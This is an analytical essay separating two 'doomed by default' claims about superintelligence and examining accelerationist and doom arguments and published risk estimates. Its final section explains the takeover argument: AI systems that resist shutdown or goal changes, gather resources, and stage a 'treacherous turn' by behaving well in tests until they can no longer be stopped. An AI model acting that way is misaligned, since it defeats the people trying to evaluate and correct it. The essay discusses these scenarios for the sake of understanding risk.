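# "Doomed by default": telling the risk from building AI apart from the risk of going without it

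## Two claims that share the words "doomed by default"

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in practically every intellectual field. No such system exists yet, though several companies are trying to build one. Writers on the long-term future sometimes say that humanity is "doomed by default", and they can mean either of two things. Some mean that superintelligence will end in catastrophe if companies go on developing it as they do now. Others mean that something else, say a nuclear war or an engineered plague, will sooner or later finish humanity off if it never builds superintelligence. In full, the claims are these:

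- **The AI claim:** if developers build superintelligence by current methods and under current conditions, the expected result is a catastrophe for humanity.
- **The no-AI claim:** if humanity never builds superintelligence, other hazards will eventually destroy humanity.

Both claims are conditional. The AI claim is about what happens if somebody builds superintelligence, and the no-AI claim is about what happens if nobody ever does. Only one of these conditions can hold, so no course of events could test both claims.

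The best-known version of the AI claim, from Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has a narrower condition than the title suggests. They predict that everyone will die if any group builds a superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques" and anything like the present understanding of AI. Adler points out in a review of the book that if AI progress tapers off first, superintelligence kills nobody. The claim would still be true in that case, because it is only about what happens if someone builds superintelligence.

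Neither claim is about a future in which humanity builds superintelligence later, by better methods. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded and Soares heads, wants all AI development to stop until someone has solved the alignment problem. An AI is aligned if its goals and conduct fit what people intend and value, and misaligned otherwise. The philosopher Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, reads Yudkowsky and Soares as favouring building superintelligence eventually, after a presumably very long delay. So someone can firmly believe the AI claim without wanting humanity to go without superintelligence forever.

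### What "default" leaves out

People who call an outcome the default assume that something is absent, but they differ about what. Some mean the outcome if nobody intervenes, as MIRI does when it calls human extinction the default unless governments halt AI development. Its research leadership puts the probability of extinction above 90% without an aggressive policy response.

At other times, "default" means the outcome if present efforts continue unchanged. MIRI also writes that the alignment problem is "not on track" to be solved before the leading companies reach smarter-than-human AI, and that the default outcome is therefore extinction. That forecast already accounts for current safety research. Some people use "default" to mean the most likely outcome, all things considered, and that judgment has to account for the chance that governments or companies become alarmed and change course.

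A claim about what will happen if nobody intervenes can be true even when that outcome is unlikely. A car on a winding road will be in the ditch within seconds if nobody steers, but it will probably arrive safely because the driver will steer.

For AI the relation between the two is a matter of simple arithmetic. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 90% without an intervention and 10% with one, and suppose there is an 80% chance that the intervention happens. Only the 90% resembles a published estimate; the other two numbers are there for illustration. The overall chance is then

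0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26

Catastrophe is the default if nobody intervenes, but the most likely outcome is still that it doesn't happen. If the chance of intervention drops to 20%, the overall chance of catastrophe rises to 74%. Two people could therefore agree on everything technical and still disagree about whether humanity is "doomed", because one of them thinks governments are more likely to intervene.

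Published estimates differ in the same way. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, starts from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of about a 10% risk of existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century, which already accounts for serious efforts to reduce the risk. McAleese thinks the risk could be 90% or higher if nobody had done any alignment work before superintelligence arrived. For a superintelligence created in 2022, with the limited alignment work that existed by then, he guesses 50% but calls this very uncertain. Each estimate assumes different conditions, though readers who saw them separately might think they conflict.

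Even "if nobody intervenes" is unclear unless the writer specifies the intervention. McAleese's 90% applies if nobody does alignment research. MIRI's applies if governments don't respond forcefully, however much safety work companies do.

People also disagree about what belongs in the baseline. In the discussion under *The Problem*, an essay from MIRI, one critic estimates that a three-year period with roughly human-level systems, before any became clearly superhuman, would make an AI takeover about a third as likely. A defender of the essay replies that guesses about that period deserve little confidence, and links this to MIRI's habit of talking about default outcomes. A critic answers that they don't accept that doom is clearly the default. Leaving out whatever is hard to predict keeps an argument simple, but it also leaves out some of the ways things could go well.

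As worded above, the AI claim concerns the present course, with current methods and conditions. It does not imply that catastrophe is the most likely future overall, since that also depends on whether anyone builds superintelligence and whether the methods improve first. The no-AI claim has to meet a stricter standard, because a civilisation without superintelligence would still have telescopes, vaccines and treaties. The claim is true only if the hazards would doom that civilisation despite these defences.

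### Four things people call doom

"Doom", like "default", is imprecise. Axios' September 2026 explainer *Here's how AI could kill us all* notes that some people mean human extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. It also lists several people's "p(doom)", their estimate of the probability that AI causes such a disaster: around 20% from Elon Musk, 10–25% from Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and 10–20% from the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton. Hinton calls such numbers wild guesses, and the people giving them may not be estimating the probability of the same event.

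Four outcomes need separate names.

Extinction is the death of every human being, with no descendants.

An existential catastrophe is extinction or any other permanent loss of most of what humanity could have become, such as a future in which people survive but never escape the control of a misaligned AI. Definitions vary slightly. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, count a catastrophe that kills everyone or one that permanently sets global welfare to about zero. An older definition of Bostrom's, quoted in *Endgame Philosophy*, covers the annihilation of "Earth-originating intelligent life" or the permanent and drastic curtailment of its potential. That phrase could include machines, so human extinction might not count if a flourishing machine civilisation survived. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) limits its definition to humanity, which is more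 useful here because both claims are about what happens to humans.

Civilisational collapse is the loss of organised society over most of the world. People may survive it and recover. Bostrom's typology separates global disasters that humanity can endure from existential ones, however much suffering they cause.

The last is the ordinary death of everyone now alive, from age, disease or accident. Bostrom puts the present toll at 170,000 people a day, and he means these deaths when he writes that one could equally say that everyone dies if nobody builds AI. Unless medicine changes a great deal, every living person will die this way even if humanity goes on for a million years.

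Extinction is only one kind of existential catastrophe. A collapse may not be an existential catastrophe at all, and everyone alive today could die an ordinary death without any of these happening. Even careful writers confuse these terms. Betz (2017), in *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, reconstructs the argument of Bostrom's 2014 book, which has a chapter titled "Is the default outcome doom?". He states the thesis as a "plausible default outcome" of existential catastrophe, then explains existential catastrophe as the extinction of human civilisation. A reader could take this to mean that everybody dies, that society falls apart, or that the future is permanently worse.

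In the AI claim, "catastrophe" means an existential catastrophe. Yudkowsky and Soares hold the narrower and stronger view that everyone dies. In the no-AI claim, "destroy" has to mean extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The fact that people are mortal does not make that claim true.

### Risks that add up and risks that come once

Bostrom compares humanity's position to that of a patient with severe heart disease. Without treatment, the chance of a fatal heart attack on any given day is small, but the risk accumulates. Surgery concentrates the danger in a few hours, and a patient who survives it can expect to live many more years.

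The untreated disease is a state risk, which accumulates for as long as a condition lasts. The operation is a step risk, also called a transition risk, which the patient incurs once, in passing from one condition to another. *State vs. step risk*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, traces the distinction to Bostrom's 2014 book, with some earlier mentions, and gives asteroids as an example of a state risk. If nobody deflects asteroids, a large one is more likely to hit Earth by 2030 than by 2029, because there is another year in which it could hit.

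State risks have a convenient measure in the hazard rate, the probability that a disaster happens in a given year if it has not happened before. With a constant hazard rate *h*, the probability of disaster within *T* years is

1 − (1 − *h*)^*T*

A constant risk of one in a thousand per year adds up to about 10% over a century and 63% over a millennium, and it approaches certainty over longer periods. The "eventually" in the no-AI claim therefore depends on the annual risk not falling too quickly. If the risk started at the same rate but halved every century, the total would never pass about 18%. Showing that some risk exists every year is therefore not enough to establish the no-AI claim.

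The AI claim describes a step risk. McAleese explains that the danger spikes when the first superintelligence arrives, and that the total risk then stops rising, either because the catastrophe has happened or because an aligned superintelligence can prevent further ones. This picture is probably too simple. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* argues that danger from AI can also build up gradually, and Bostrom, who assumes a single launch for simplicity, grants that there may instead be a series of advances and deployments. "Step risk" is still a fair description of what Yudkowsky and Soares warn about.

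The no-AI claim mainly describes state risk. Some hazards in a world without superintelligence are step risks, though, and McAleese names advanced synthetic biology and molecular nanotechnology as possible sources. Each step is a single gamble, but the risk from a long series of them, each with a new technology, accumulates over the centuries much as a state risk does, so the claim can cover them too.

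A person can believe in some background risk without believing the no-AI claim. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading guide to Bostrom's 2014 book, he judged the state risks of the world before superintelligence to be low compared with the step risk from AI. In 2026 he writes that existential risk without superintelligence looks set to increase as other powerful technologies appear. Neither view implies that humanity is bound to perish without superintelligence.

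### Why both claims can be true

Each claim can be true or false whatever the other one is, which gives four combinations.

| AI claim | No-AI claim | What that would mean |
|---|---|---|
| True | True | Building superintelligence by current methods leads to catastrophe, and never building it leads to destruction in the end. The way out is to build it by safer methods or under better conditions. |
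| True | False | Building it by current methods leads to catastrophe. Humanity could last without it. |
| False | True | Catastrophe is not the expected result of building it by current methods. Never building it is fatal in the long run. |
| False | False | Catastrophe is not the expected result of building it, and humanity could last without it. The choice turns on benefits and on the risks that remain. |

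None of these rows contains a contradiction, because the two claims depend on separate probabilities. The AI claim depends on the probability of catastrophe if someone builds superintelligence in the present way, and the no-AI claim depends on the probability of destruction if nobody ever builds it. These probabilities need not sum to one, so both could be 95%, or both 5%. "False" in the table does not mean "safe". If superintelligence carried a 10% chance of extinction, the AI claim would be false, but the danger would still be enormous.

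Neither claim is evidence for the other. A failed alignment experiment, for example, is not evidence about the chance of a supervolcano. Some facts are relevant to both claims. If governments are bad at handling dangerous technology, that is a reason to worry about both AI and engineered pathogens. But the evidence in that case is the governments' record, and anyone who cites it has to show how it applies to each claim.

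Accelerationism here means the view that companies should develop AI as fast as possible, or at least faster than they do now. Effective accelerationism, or "e/acc", is one movement that holds this view. Of the four combinations, a false AI claim with a true no-AI claim supports accelerationism best. Even that combination doesn't settle how fast to develop AI, because waiting fifty years to build superintelligence is different from never building it.

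## How to tell which claim an argument makes

Arguments about AI and human survival often leave out the details that determine which claim they support. A reader can fill in those details by rewriting the argument as a sentence with five blanks: if *(condition)*, then *(loss)* will happen by *(deadline)* with *(probability)*, compared with what would happen under *(alternative)*.

1. The condition is whatever has to hold for the prediction to apply. For example, somebody builds superintelligence soon, or somebody builds it after decades of delay, or nobody ever does.
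2. The loss can be extinction, another kind of existential catastrophe, a collapse, a slow decline, or a number of individual deaths.
3. The deadline can be the end of the decade, the end of the century, or any time at all.
4. The probability can be a number, or a word like "could" or "certain".
5. The alternative is the other course of action the author has in mind, such as slower development or no development at all.

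The best clue to which claim an author is making is the condition they start from. An author who supposes that somebody builds superintelligence by current methods may be arguing for the AI claim, and one who supposes that nobody ever builds it may be arguing for the no-AI claim. A prediction about a ten-year pause supports neither. The probability matters too, since a 10% chance that AI kills everyone is too low to amount to the AI claim.

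The next step is to fill in the blanks separately for the premises and the conclusion, then compare them. Suppose a roofer tells a homeowner that every roof eventually leaks, so she should replace hers this week. The premise is that a roof nobody ever replaces will leak at some point. The conclusion is about whether to replace the roof now or, say, next summer. Both the deadline and the alternative have changed. The roof may still need replacing this week, but the roofer would have to show that it is likely to leak before next summer, and the fact that every roof eventually leaks is no evidence of that.

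So a mismatch doesn't refute a conclusion. It shows which premise is missing, and the author may be able to supply it.

An author can safely move from an earlier deadline to a later one, because extinction by 2050 is also extinction by 2100. Extinction is also always an existential catastrophe and always ends organised society, so each of those outcomes is at least as likely as extinction. The reverse moves need more evidence. For example, a disaster that is likely within a thousand years may be very unlikely within ten.

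### When the deadline changes

Joscha Bach, a cognitive scientist who studies machine consciousness, has made an argument much like the roofer's. He gave a talk at the California Institute for Machine Consciousness in late May 2025, and Benzinga's *Delaying Artificial Intelligence The Real Existential Risk Says Joscha Bach* quotes two remarks from it. One is that "over a long enough time span, it's certain something will lead to our extinction". The other is that he is "much more afraid that we don't build AI than that we build it". With the blanks filled in, the two remarks look like this:

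| Blank | Premise | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | None given | Nobody builds AI |
| Loss | Human extinction | Presumably the same |
| Deadline | Any time, however distant | None given, but near enough to affect what people do now |
| Probability | Certain | Higher, or at least more frightening, than the risk from building AI |
| Alternative | None given | Building AI |

The main problem with Bach's premise is that it is certain only over unlimited time, while the danger from AI, if it is real, would arrive within years or decades. The premise would be just as true if the background risk were a constant one in a million per year, and a risk that low would give nobody a reason to hurry.

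The condition changes as well. If something is certain to cause human extinction eventually, it is certain whether or not anyone builds AI, so it is not by itself a reason to fear one course more than the other. Bach needs the further premise that AI would remove the hazards, and he does hold it. According to Benzinga, he thinks scaling up intelligent machines is the only credible way to invent defences for the whole planet.

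Bach also has an answer about the deadline, since he describes civilisation's present freedom from famine and predators as a temporary "bubble" that will burst. If it were going to burst within a few decades, his premise would no longer depend on an unlimited stretch of time, and the comparison with AI would make sense. He would then need evidence of how long the bubble will last, and Benzinga's report of 2 June 2025 gives none. However, the report prints the two remarks with an ellipsis between them, so Bach may have supplied the missing step in the omitted words.

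Two years earlier, an interviewer had pressed Bach on this point. In The Inside View's *Joscha Bach on how to stop worrying and love AI*, Bach compares humanity to a swarm of locusts because it has multiplied quickly on resources it may not be able to sustain. He doubts that humans are the kind of species that lasts tens of millions of years. "Per default, we are dead," he says. The host, Michaël, replies that this could mean either that asteroids, nuclear wars and other hazards add up over millions of years, or that something other than AI will kill everyone within a century or two, which he calls a bigger claim.

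Bach answers "Right" and then talks about the fall of technological civilisation, without specifying a time period. Michaël tries again, asking how likely it is that most people will die within 50 years from causes other than AI. Bach says he cannot put a number on this, because 50-year forecasts are usually terrible when so many factors interact.

That is reasonable, but it gives no deadline or probability, and nobody can compare two risks when one of them has neither. Bach thinks it possible but "not super likely" that AI will deliberately wipe out humanity. In a more recent interview, Info-Tech's *Our Guest Joscha Bach Discusses*, he says the truth is probably far more complicated than the story in which AI replaces humans as a successor species. If complexity is a reason to distrust predictions that AI will kill everyone, it is also a reason to distrust predictions that civilisation will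 fall without AI.

### When the alternative changes

Bach describes his fear by comparing building AI with not building it. Benzinga's headline describes the danger as "delaying" AI, and the article's opening sentence presents a choice between dragging our feet and building too fast. These comparisons differ because delaying superintelligence by ten years would expose humanity to the background hazards for ten extra years, while never building it would expose humanity to them for as long as humanity lasts.

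Bach would probably accept the headline, since he told The Inside View that AI research is still too slow. But in the same conversation he said it is pretty much certain that somebody will build human-level AI, and that people can influence only who builds it and how. On that view, the condition of the no-AI claim, a world that goes without AI forever, is not an option, so fear of it is a weak guide to choosing among the options that remain.

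The same change appears in the founding texts of effective accelerationism, a movement started by Guillaume Verdon, a physicist known online as Beff Jezos. His *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022) bases the case for speed on thermodynamics. He starts from a theory that matter tends to arrange itself in ways that capture more energy and turn it into entropy, and he treats life, intelligence and capitalism as products of that tendency. He argues that variety helps systems adapt and that central control suppresses it, so an adaptive system will eventually outperform a static one. Near the end, he writes that keeping humanity and civilisation in their current state, in a "static equilibrium", is "a recipe for catastrophic failure".

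If all of that is correct, a civilisation should not stand still, but it doesn't follow that it should develop AI as fast as it can, because there are other ways to make progress. People could go on improving vaccines, energy supplies and specialised AI systems without building superintelligence, or build superintelligence after another twenty years of safety research.

The people Verdon argues against mostly want something of this kind. MIRI's proposed halt would end once someone had solved alignment. In 2026 researchers and executives from several leading AI companies signed a statement on pacing the frontier, which the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark reprinted in his newsletter. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" the automation of AI research. They don't seem to want stasis, since the statement opens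 with the hope that AI could help create a dramatically better future.

Verdon also argues that excessive regulation suppresses variety and so slows progress towards more useful technologies. This argument does address slower development, the policy people propose, but the loss he describes is slower progress rather than catastrophic failure. His argument about catastrophe addresses a policy that few people propose.

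His more recent statements widen the choice a little. In a 2026 interview on Manifold, the physicist Steve Hsu's podcast, he says humans undoubtedly need to advance technologically to persist as a civilisation. He says people who remain biological and static will gradually become less fit and die out. The other paths he describes are rapid biological change, perhaps guided by machines, and merging with machines. He also expects some machines to exist entirely apart from humans. He does not list slower development of AI as an option.

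He also admits that a lineage that changes very quickly loses its connection to what it started from. Anyone who wants the future to contain something recognisably human therefore has to weigh the danger of changing too slowly against the danger of changing too fast. That trade-off could favour a moderate pace as easily as the fastest possible one.

Verdon could reply that slowing down leads to stopping. Scott Alexander reports a version of this worry in a 2023 summary of a debate about pausing AI on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. One participant, Matthew Barnett, pointed out that some supposedly temporary moratoria have become permanent, such as the one on above-ground nuclear tests, and that some regulators became so strict that construction of nuclear plants all but stopped for decades. If a pause on AI went the same way, delaying AI would in effect mean never building it.

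This is the right kind of repair because it supplies a missing premise. How much it helps depends on how likely a pause is to become permanent. If the chance were 10%, a pause would carry a tenth of the danger of going without superintelligence forever, plus the danger of the delay itself. Alexander thinks a lasting pause is unlikely. When he changed the settings of an online forecasting model to severely limit everyone's computing power, the predicted arrival of transformative AI moved only from 2040 to 2070. But he isn't entirely reassured, because people a century ago would not have expected California to come so close to banning new houses. Barnett replied that a ban on AI, unlike a restriction on housing, would fail if even one country allowed an exception. That makes the permanent pause Barnett warned about harder to sustain.

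### When the loss changes

In his interview with The Inside View, Bach uses "dead by default" for at least three different losses. He first says that he expects the human species to expire. When Michaël asks what he means, he says that what will end is perhaps not the species but a civilisation that lives in peace with plenty of food. Later he says that each person is "completely dead by default", because the best anyone can hope for is to grow old and die without too much pain. Only the first of these is extinction. In his interview with Info-Tech, he adds economic decline, complaining of regulation that blocks new houses and railways and saying that the economy would be in recession without the AI boom. These may be good reasons to want a productive AI industry, but none of them obviously makes human extinction more likely. Evidence for one of these losses is not evidence for another just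 because Bach worries about both.

With effective accelerationism (e/acc), the question is who or what has to survive. Verdon, writing as Beff, says that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life", and that intelligence will have to move to non-biological materials to reach the stars. On Manifold, Hsu puts to him the view that nothing could compensate for the disappearance of humans, however much better their successors were. Verdon answers that natural selection would produce this attachment, and that he prefers an impartial standard. He wants civilisation, in which he includes machines, to last as long as possible.

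How an argument defines the loss can remove most of the risk from building AI before anyone looks at the evidence. If the loss is the death of all humans, a takeover by capable machines that leaves no humans alive is the worst outcome. If the loss is the end of intelligence, the same takeover may not be a loss at all, while a plague that kills everyone before such machines exist still is.

Verdon can reply that his position is consistent, and he is right if he means intelligence in general throughout. But then the argument isn't addressed to people who want humans to survive, and a listener who hears "we will die out unless we accelerate" may not realise who "we" are. A reader commenting under the *Notes* makes a related complaint, imagining a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because the universe wills that her nutrients return to the ecosystem. The reader objects to the step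 from what physics favours to what people ought to want. The five blanks don't test that step, so a bad argument can still pass the whole procedure.

The investor Marc Andreessen describes another loss in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). He argues that people will die if AI is slowed down, because AI could prevent many deaths from common causes such as car crashes and pandemics. He calls the deaths that result from holding AI back a form of murder. He chooses a better alternative than Verdon does, because he compares faster AI with slower AI. His deadline is also clear, because the deaths occur during the delay. His argument that slower AI would lead to more deaths holds up if one accepts that AI would save lives.

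The kind of loss at issue changes only when someone offers this argument as an answer to people who fear extinction. Deaths from car crashes don't threaten the species, and showing that delay causes deaths doesn't show that it causes more than it prevents. A delay that removed even a small chance of everyone dying could prevent more deaths than it caused, a comparison that Bostrom makes explicit in his 2026 paper. The condition also needs care, because AI that makes cars safer need not be superintelligent. Some of the lives Andreessen has in mind could perhaps be saved under a policy that restricted only the most powerful systems.

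Andreessen can reply that there is no danger to weigh. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, also from 2023, he dismisses the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity as a category error, arguing that AI isn't alive and doesn't want anything. If the risk from AI is zero, any life that faster development saves is a net gain. But the dispute then depends on whether the risk is zero, and the number of preventable deaths from other causes is almost irrelevant because it isn't evidence about that risk.

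### Two estimates that don't add up to a case for speed

In his post on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander treats the two claims separately. He puts the chance that AI will destroy the world at about 20%. He also expects the future to be "short and grim" if humanity never gets AI. He thinks people would most likely kill themselves with synthetic biology, and that otherwise stagnation, rising authoritarianism, falling birth rates and decaying institutions would impoverish the world. He gives at least a 50% chance that, without AI, humanity will end up "dead or careening towards Venezuela" within 100 years.

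Alexander puts the risk from building AI at 20% and the risk from going without it at 50%, but he says explicitly that this doesn't commit him to supporting accelerationism. He argues that short, carefully designed pauses could make AI much more likely to go well without adding much to the risk of social collapse.

The blanks show why he is right to resist the subtraction. His 50% applies only if humanity doesn't get AI at any point in the next century, and no pause he is considering would last that long. A 50% risk spread evenly over the century is about 0.7% a year, so a five-year pause would carry a risk of a little over 3%. He expects the decline to take a few generations to reach crisis level, so the risk would be lower than that at first.

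The two figures also cover different losses. The 20% covers only the destruction of the world, while the 50% also includes severe decline like Venezuela's, which people live through and may recover from. Nobody can say whether extinction is more likely with AI or without it unless they know how much of the 50% is decline.

Alexander rejects the AI claim and comes close to accepting the no-AI claim, the combination that most favours accelerationism. Yet he is willing to try a pause, either until a regulator is in place or just before AI becomes dangerous, for as long as the leading developers' lead allows.

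Alexander's figures are only his own guesses, and readers criticized both. One commenter checked the links he offers as evidence of decline and found that they fall far short of supporting it. Some are about slower growth or the rising cost of services, both of which have coexisted with two centuries of progress, and in one Alexander argues that falling birth rates are less threatening than some people believe. Another commenter asked what the 20% was based on, and added that a 20% chance of destroying the world is more than enough reason to stop. Barnett told Alexander that his forecast of social decay was no less far-fetched than the global AI ban Alexander considered unlikely.

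These objections are about whether the numbers are right. He would be right not to draw an accelerationist conclusion from them whatever the numbers were, because the two estimates have different conditions and cover different losses.

### Warnings that readers take for forecasts

People who are hostile to AI companies can make the same kind of mistake in the opposite direction. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and just left Anthropic, posted on X that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Forlini (2026) counted more than 150 million views within two days. O'Connell (2026) reports in *For 10 years I've listened to people say AI will kill us* that Coxon put the probability at about 10% and that Amodei publicly agreed with the assessment.

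Two Anthropic employees supported Coxon in posts that the computer scientist Cal Newport quotes. Evan Hubinger, who heads alignment science at the company, gave his own figure and wrote that Anthropic does not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. Samuel Marks wrote that more senior employees tend to be more concerned. A year earlier, Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, had said that extinction is so bad that even a 1% chance of it would be unacceptable (Fortune, 2025). The four warnings sound alike but make different claims.

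| Speaker | Loss | Deadline | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon | Everyone dies | End of the decade | About 10% |
| Hubinger | Everyone dies | Within ten years | Over 10% |
| Marks | Extinction or a similarly bad outcome | Possibly in the next few years | "Could", with no number |
| Bengio | Extinction | None for extinction; major risks may appear in five to ten years | None; 1% is his example of an unacceptable chance |

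Defector's *What If We Could Have A Future?*, an attack on the people who issue such warnings, quotes Coxon's and Hubinger's posts and later calls them "predictions of doom". But Coxon gave disaster a 10% chance by 2030, which means he thought it probably wouldn't happen by then. If everyone is still alive in 2030, that won't show his warning was wrong. Newport goes further in his title, which says Anthropic has "threatened" to kill billions of people. A threat states what someone intends to do, whereas Hubinger was describing something he fears and says Anthropic is doing its best to prevent.

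The critics have a good point that doesn't depend on the misreading. A company that thinks its product has a one in ten chance of killing everyone needs a very good reason to continue, even though the product probably won't. The Defector essay also argues that many people in the industry want the public to treat AI as inevitable and discuss how to build it, so that collectively refusing to build it is no longer considered an option. That is a fair complaint about some of them, and it also applies to Bach and Verdon, who both regard the development of AI as unstoppable.

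None of the warnings makes the AI claim. Coxon's 10% is also not directly comparable with the estimates that do, because it is the probability of disaster before 2030 and so includes the possibility that nobody builds superintelligence by then. If he thought superintelligence had a 50% chance of arriving before 2030, and that only superintelligence could kill everyone, his 10% would imply a 20% chance of disaster if somebody builds it by then. If he put the chance of its arrival at 25%, the figure would be 40%. To learn how dangerous someone thinks superintelligence is, a reader needs that person's probability of disaster given that it exists.

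People can also quote an estimate for the wrong hazard. Toby Ord puts the existential risk from misaligned AI this century at about 10%, and the total from all sources, including AI, at about one in six. Quoting one in six as the risk from AI would overstate his figure by two thirds. An accelerationist who quoted it as the risk humanity runs without AI would make a worse mistake, because AI accounts for more than half of it and everything else for roughly 7 percentage points.

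Putting "could" inside a probability also changes the event it describes. Benzinga reports, without giving a source, that Geoffrey Hinton concluded in 2023 that there was a 50-50 chance that advanced systems "could wipe out humanity" within two decades. A 50% chance that AI becomes able to destroy humanity is much less alarming than a 50% chance that it does so. Axios lists Hinton at 10–20% for the chance of a disaster. The figures may differ because Hinton changed his mind, because a reporter made a mistake, or because they describe different events, and we can't tell which from Benzinga's sentence.

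### What a valid argument for acceleration needs

The best case for acceleration avoids all of these shifts. It compares building superintelligence as soon as possible with building it later, and it means existential catastrophe for humanity from beginning to end. Nobody quoted here states it in full, but it can draw on things that several of them say. It has four premises:

1. Each year without superintelligence carries a high risk of existential catastrophe from other causes.
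2. Superintelligence is the best remedy. It would remove most of that risk, and no other measure would do as much as soon.
3. Waiting makes superintelligence little safer.
4. The loss is the same throughout, so the catastrophe that superintelligence might prevent is as bad as the one it might cause.

If all four hold, humanity has a better chance of avoiding existential catastrophe by building superintelligence sooner, because each year of waiting adds a large danger from other causes and removes only a small part of the danger from AI. "Little safer" here means roughly that a year of waiting lowers the risk from AI by less than that year's background risk.

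The argument depends on a high risk in the near future. The no-AI claim is about what happens eventually, so it is not one of the premises. The argument can also hold if the AI claim is true. Suppose superintelligence carried a 60% chance of catastrophe that no further work could lower. If humanity were going to build it at some point anyway, postponing it would only add other dangers to the 60%. But at that level of risk, many people would prefer never to build it. The no-AI claim then becomes relevant, because an accelerationist would have to show that humanity's long-term chances of avoiding catastrophe without superintelligence are below 40%.

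The premise about high yearly risk is hard to support with the figures people have offered. Alexander's 50% over a century is by far the largest, but it includes decline, and he places most of the danger some generations away. Bach gives no number. To support the premise about the best remedy, an accelerationist would have to show that ordinary science and better government couldn't deal with the hazards nearly as well as superintelligence, even after allowing for the danger from superintelligence itself. Listing disasters, such as the supervolcanoes and climate change that Benzinga mentions among Bach's worries, doesn't show this.

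Accelerationists have done the most to defend the premise that waiting makes AI little safer. Bach asked on The Inside View whether anything had ever got better because people delayed it. He argued that slowing down car research would only have made safe cars come later. Michaël offered Cold War decisions to hold back from nuclear war as an example, but Bach rejected it because nobody had been planning a war and then postponed it. The car example is better, but it works only because enough people survive car accidents to learn from them. Developers can learn from the failures of weaker AI systems in the same way, but not from a failure that kills everyone.

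The debate that Alexander summarises contains stronger arguments for the same premise. One is that chips would keep improving during a pause, so developers could suddenly train much more powerful systems when it ended, and people would lose the chance to find problems gradually. Nora Belrose, the main opponent of a pause, added that development would move to illegal laboratories and countries outside the agreement, where people care less about safety. She also argued that alignment researchers need advanced models to experiment on.

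These are serious objections to a short pause or one that major countries ignore. They are less persuasive against an agreement that covers the main developers and also limits chips. As for whether alignment research needs more advanced models, Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten in 2023 that the few alignment researchers he had asked still had plenty of work to do on GPT-4. Developers have released far more capable systems since then, and Hubinger still writes that there is no plan for superintelligence. That could mean that more time would help or that it wouldn't, and an accelerationist has to defend the second interpretation.

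Because the argument must count the same loss on both sides, it can't be strengthened by adding economic decline or deaths from old age to the background risk. Either would raise the yearly figure, but the comparison would no longer be between one existential catastrophe and another. Verdon could consistently define the loss as the end of all intelligence. The danger from AI would then look much smaller, because a machine civilisation that outlived humanity would count as a success. People who would call that outcome a catastrophe could accept every step of his argument and still have no reason to hurry to build AI.

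## What bears on the claim that AI development ends in catastrophe by default

Nobody has built a superintelligence, so the case for the AI claim is mainly an argument about what one would do. Experiments on today's weaker systems can support or weaken that argument, but each experiment is usually relevant to only one or two of its steps.

### The argument from goals and power

Bostrom gave the classic version of the argument in his 2014 book, in the chapter on whether the default outcome is doom. He had already defended two of its premises in a 2012 paper on the motivation of artificial agents. Yudkowsky and Soares have since connected the argument to the way companies now make AI.

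The argument for catastrophe by default starts from the idea that intelligence does not guarantee good goals. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal (something an agent pursues for its own sake). On this view, an AI could plan better than any human and still pursue something no human would care about. The thesis is only about which combinations are possible, so someone can accept it and still expect developers to give their systems good goals.

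The next step in the argument is that most goals make the same few things useful. Bostrom calls this the instrumental convergence thesis. In *Instrumental Convergence*, part of the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares compare it to drivers who are headed to different places but nearly all have to stop for fuel. An AI with almost any goal has a use for computing power and money. It also has a reason to avoid being switched off, since it could then do little to achieve its goal. *The Problem* adds that such an AI would resist attempts to change its goal, because a version with a new goal would stop working towards the old one. The argument only requires the AI to be indifferent to people, not to hate them or have a survival instinct.

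The argument then needs a reason to think the goals will be bad. Yudkowsky and Soares say that training does not reliably produce the goals developers intend. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), a review of their book, describes how training works. Engineers arrange billions of numbers in a repetitive structure, and an algorithm adjusts them for months while processing trillions of words. The final numbers determine how the model behaves, but nobody can work out what it will do by looking at them.

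Training rewards behaviour, and different goals can lead to the same behaviour. A system that aims to help people and one that aims to get high ratings from them may act identically until an unhelpful answer would get the higher rating. MIRI makes the same point with evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who survived and had children, but it gave them a taste for sugar and fat rather than a desire to spread their genes. That taste was a good guide to nutrition until people invented junk food. MIRI considers getting any particular goal into a superintelligence a more fundamental problem than choosing a safe one. It thinks developers are so far from being able to instil a chosen goal that they couldn't yet cause a disaster by choosing the wrong one.

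The last step is that a superintelligence could overpower humanity. Bostrom argued that the first one might gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the fight to one between a cavalry regiment from 1825 and a modern army. MIRI sees no reason for AI progress to stop at the human level, and notes that transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire. It also cites AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go from scratch and surpassed every human player in three days. That shows how quickly a system can overtake people at one task, but taking over the world would be a very different problem from Go, which has fixed rules and no hidden information.

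If all four steps are right, a superintelligence would have goals nobody intended and both a reason and the power to take resources that people need, which would kill humanity as a side effect.

Developers would test a system before releasing it, but Bostrom argued that an AI with bad goals would have a reason to behave well in tests, because good behaviour would get it released. It would act on its real goals only once nobody could stop it, which he called a treacherous turn. Because this is possible, no amount of good behaviour could prove a system safe. But if bad behaviour in a test is evidence of danger, its absence must be at least slight evidence of safety. People who cite alarming test results in support of the AI claim therefore have to give some weight to reassuring ones.

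### Where the condition comes in

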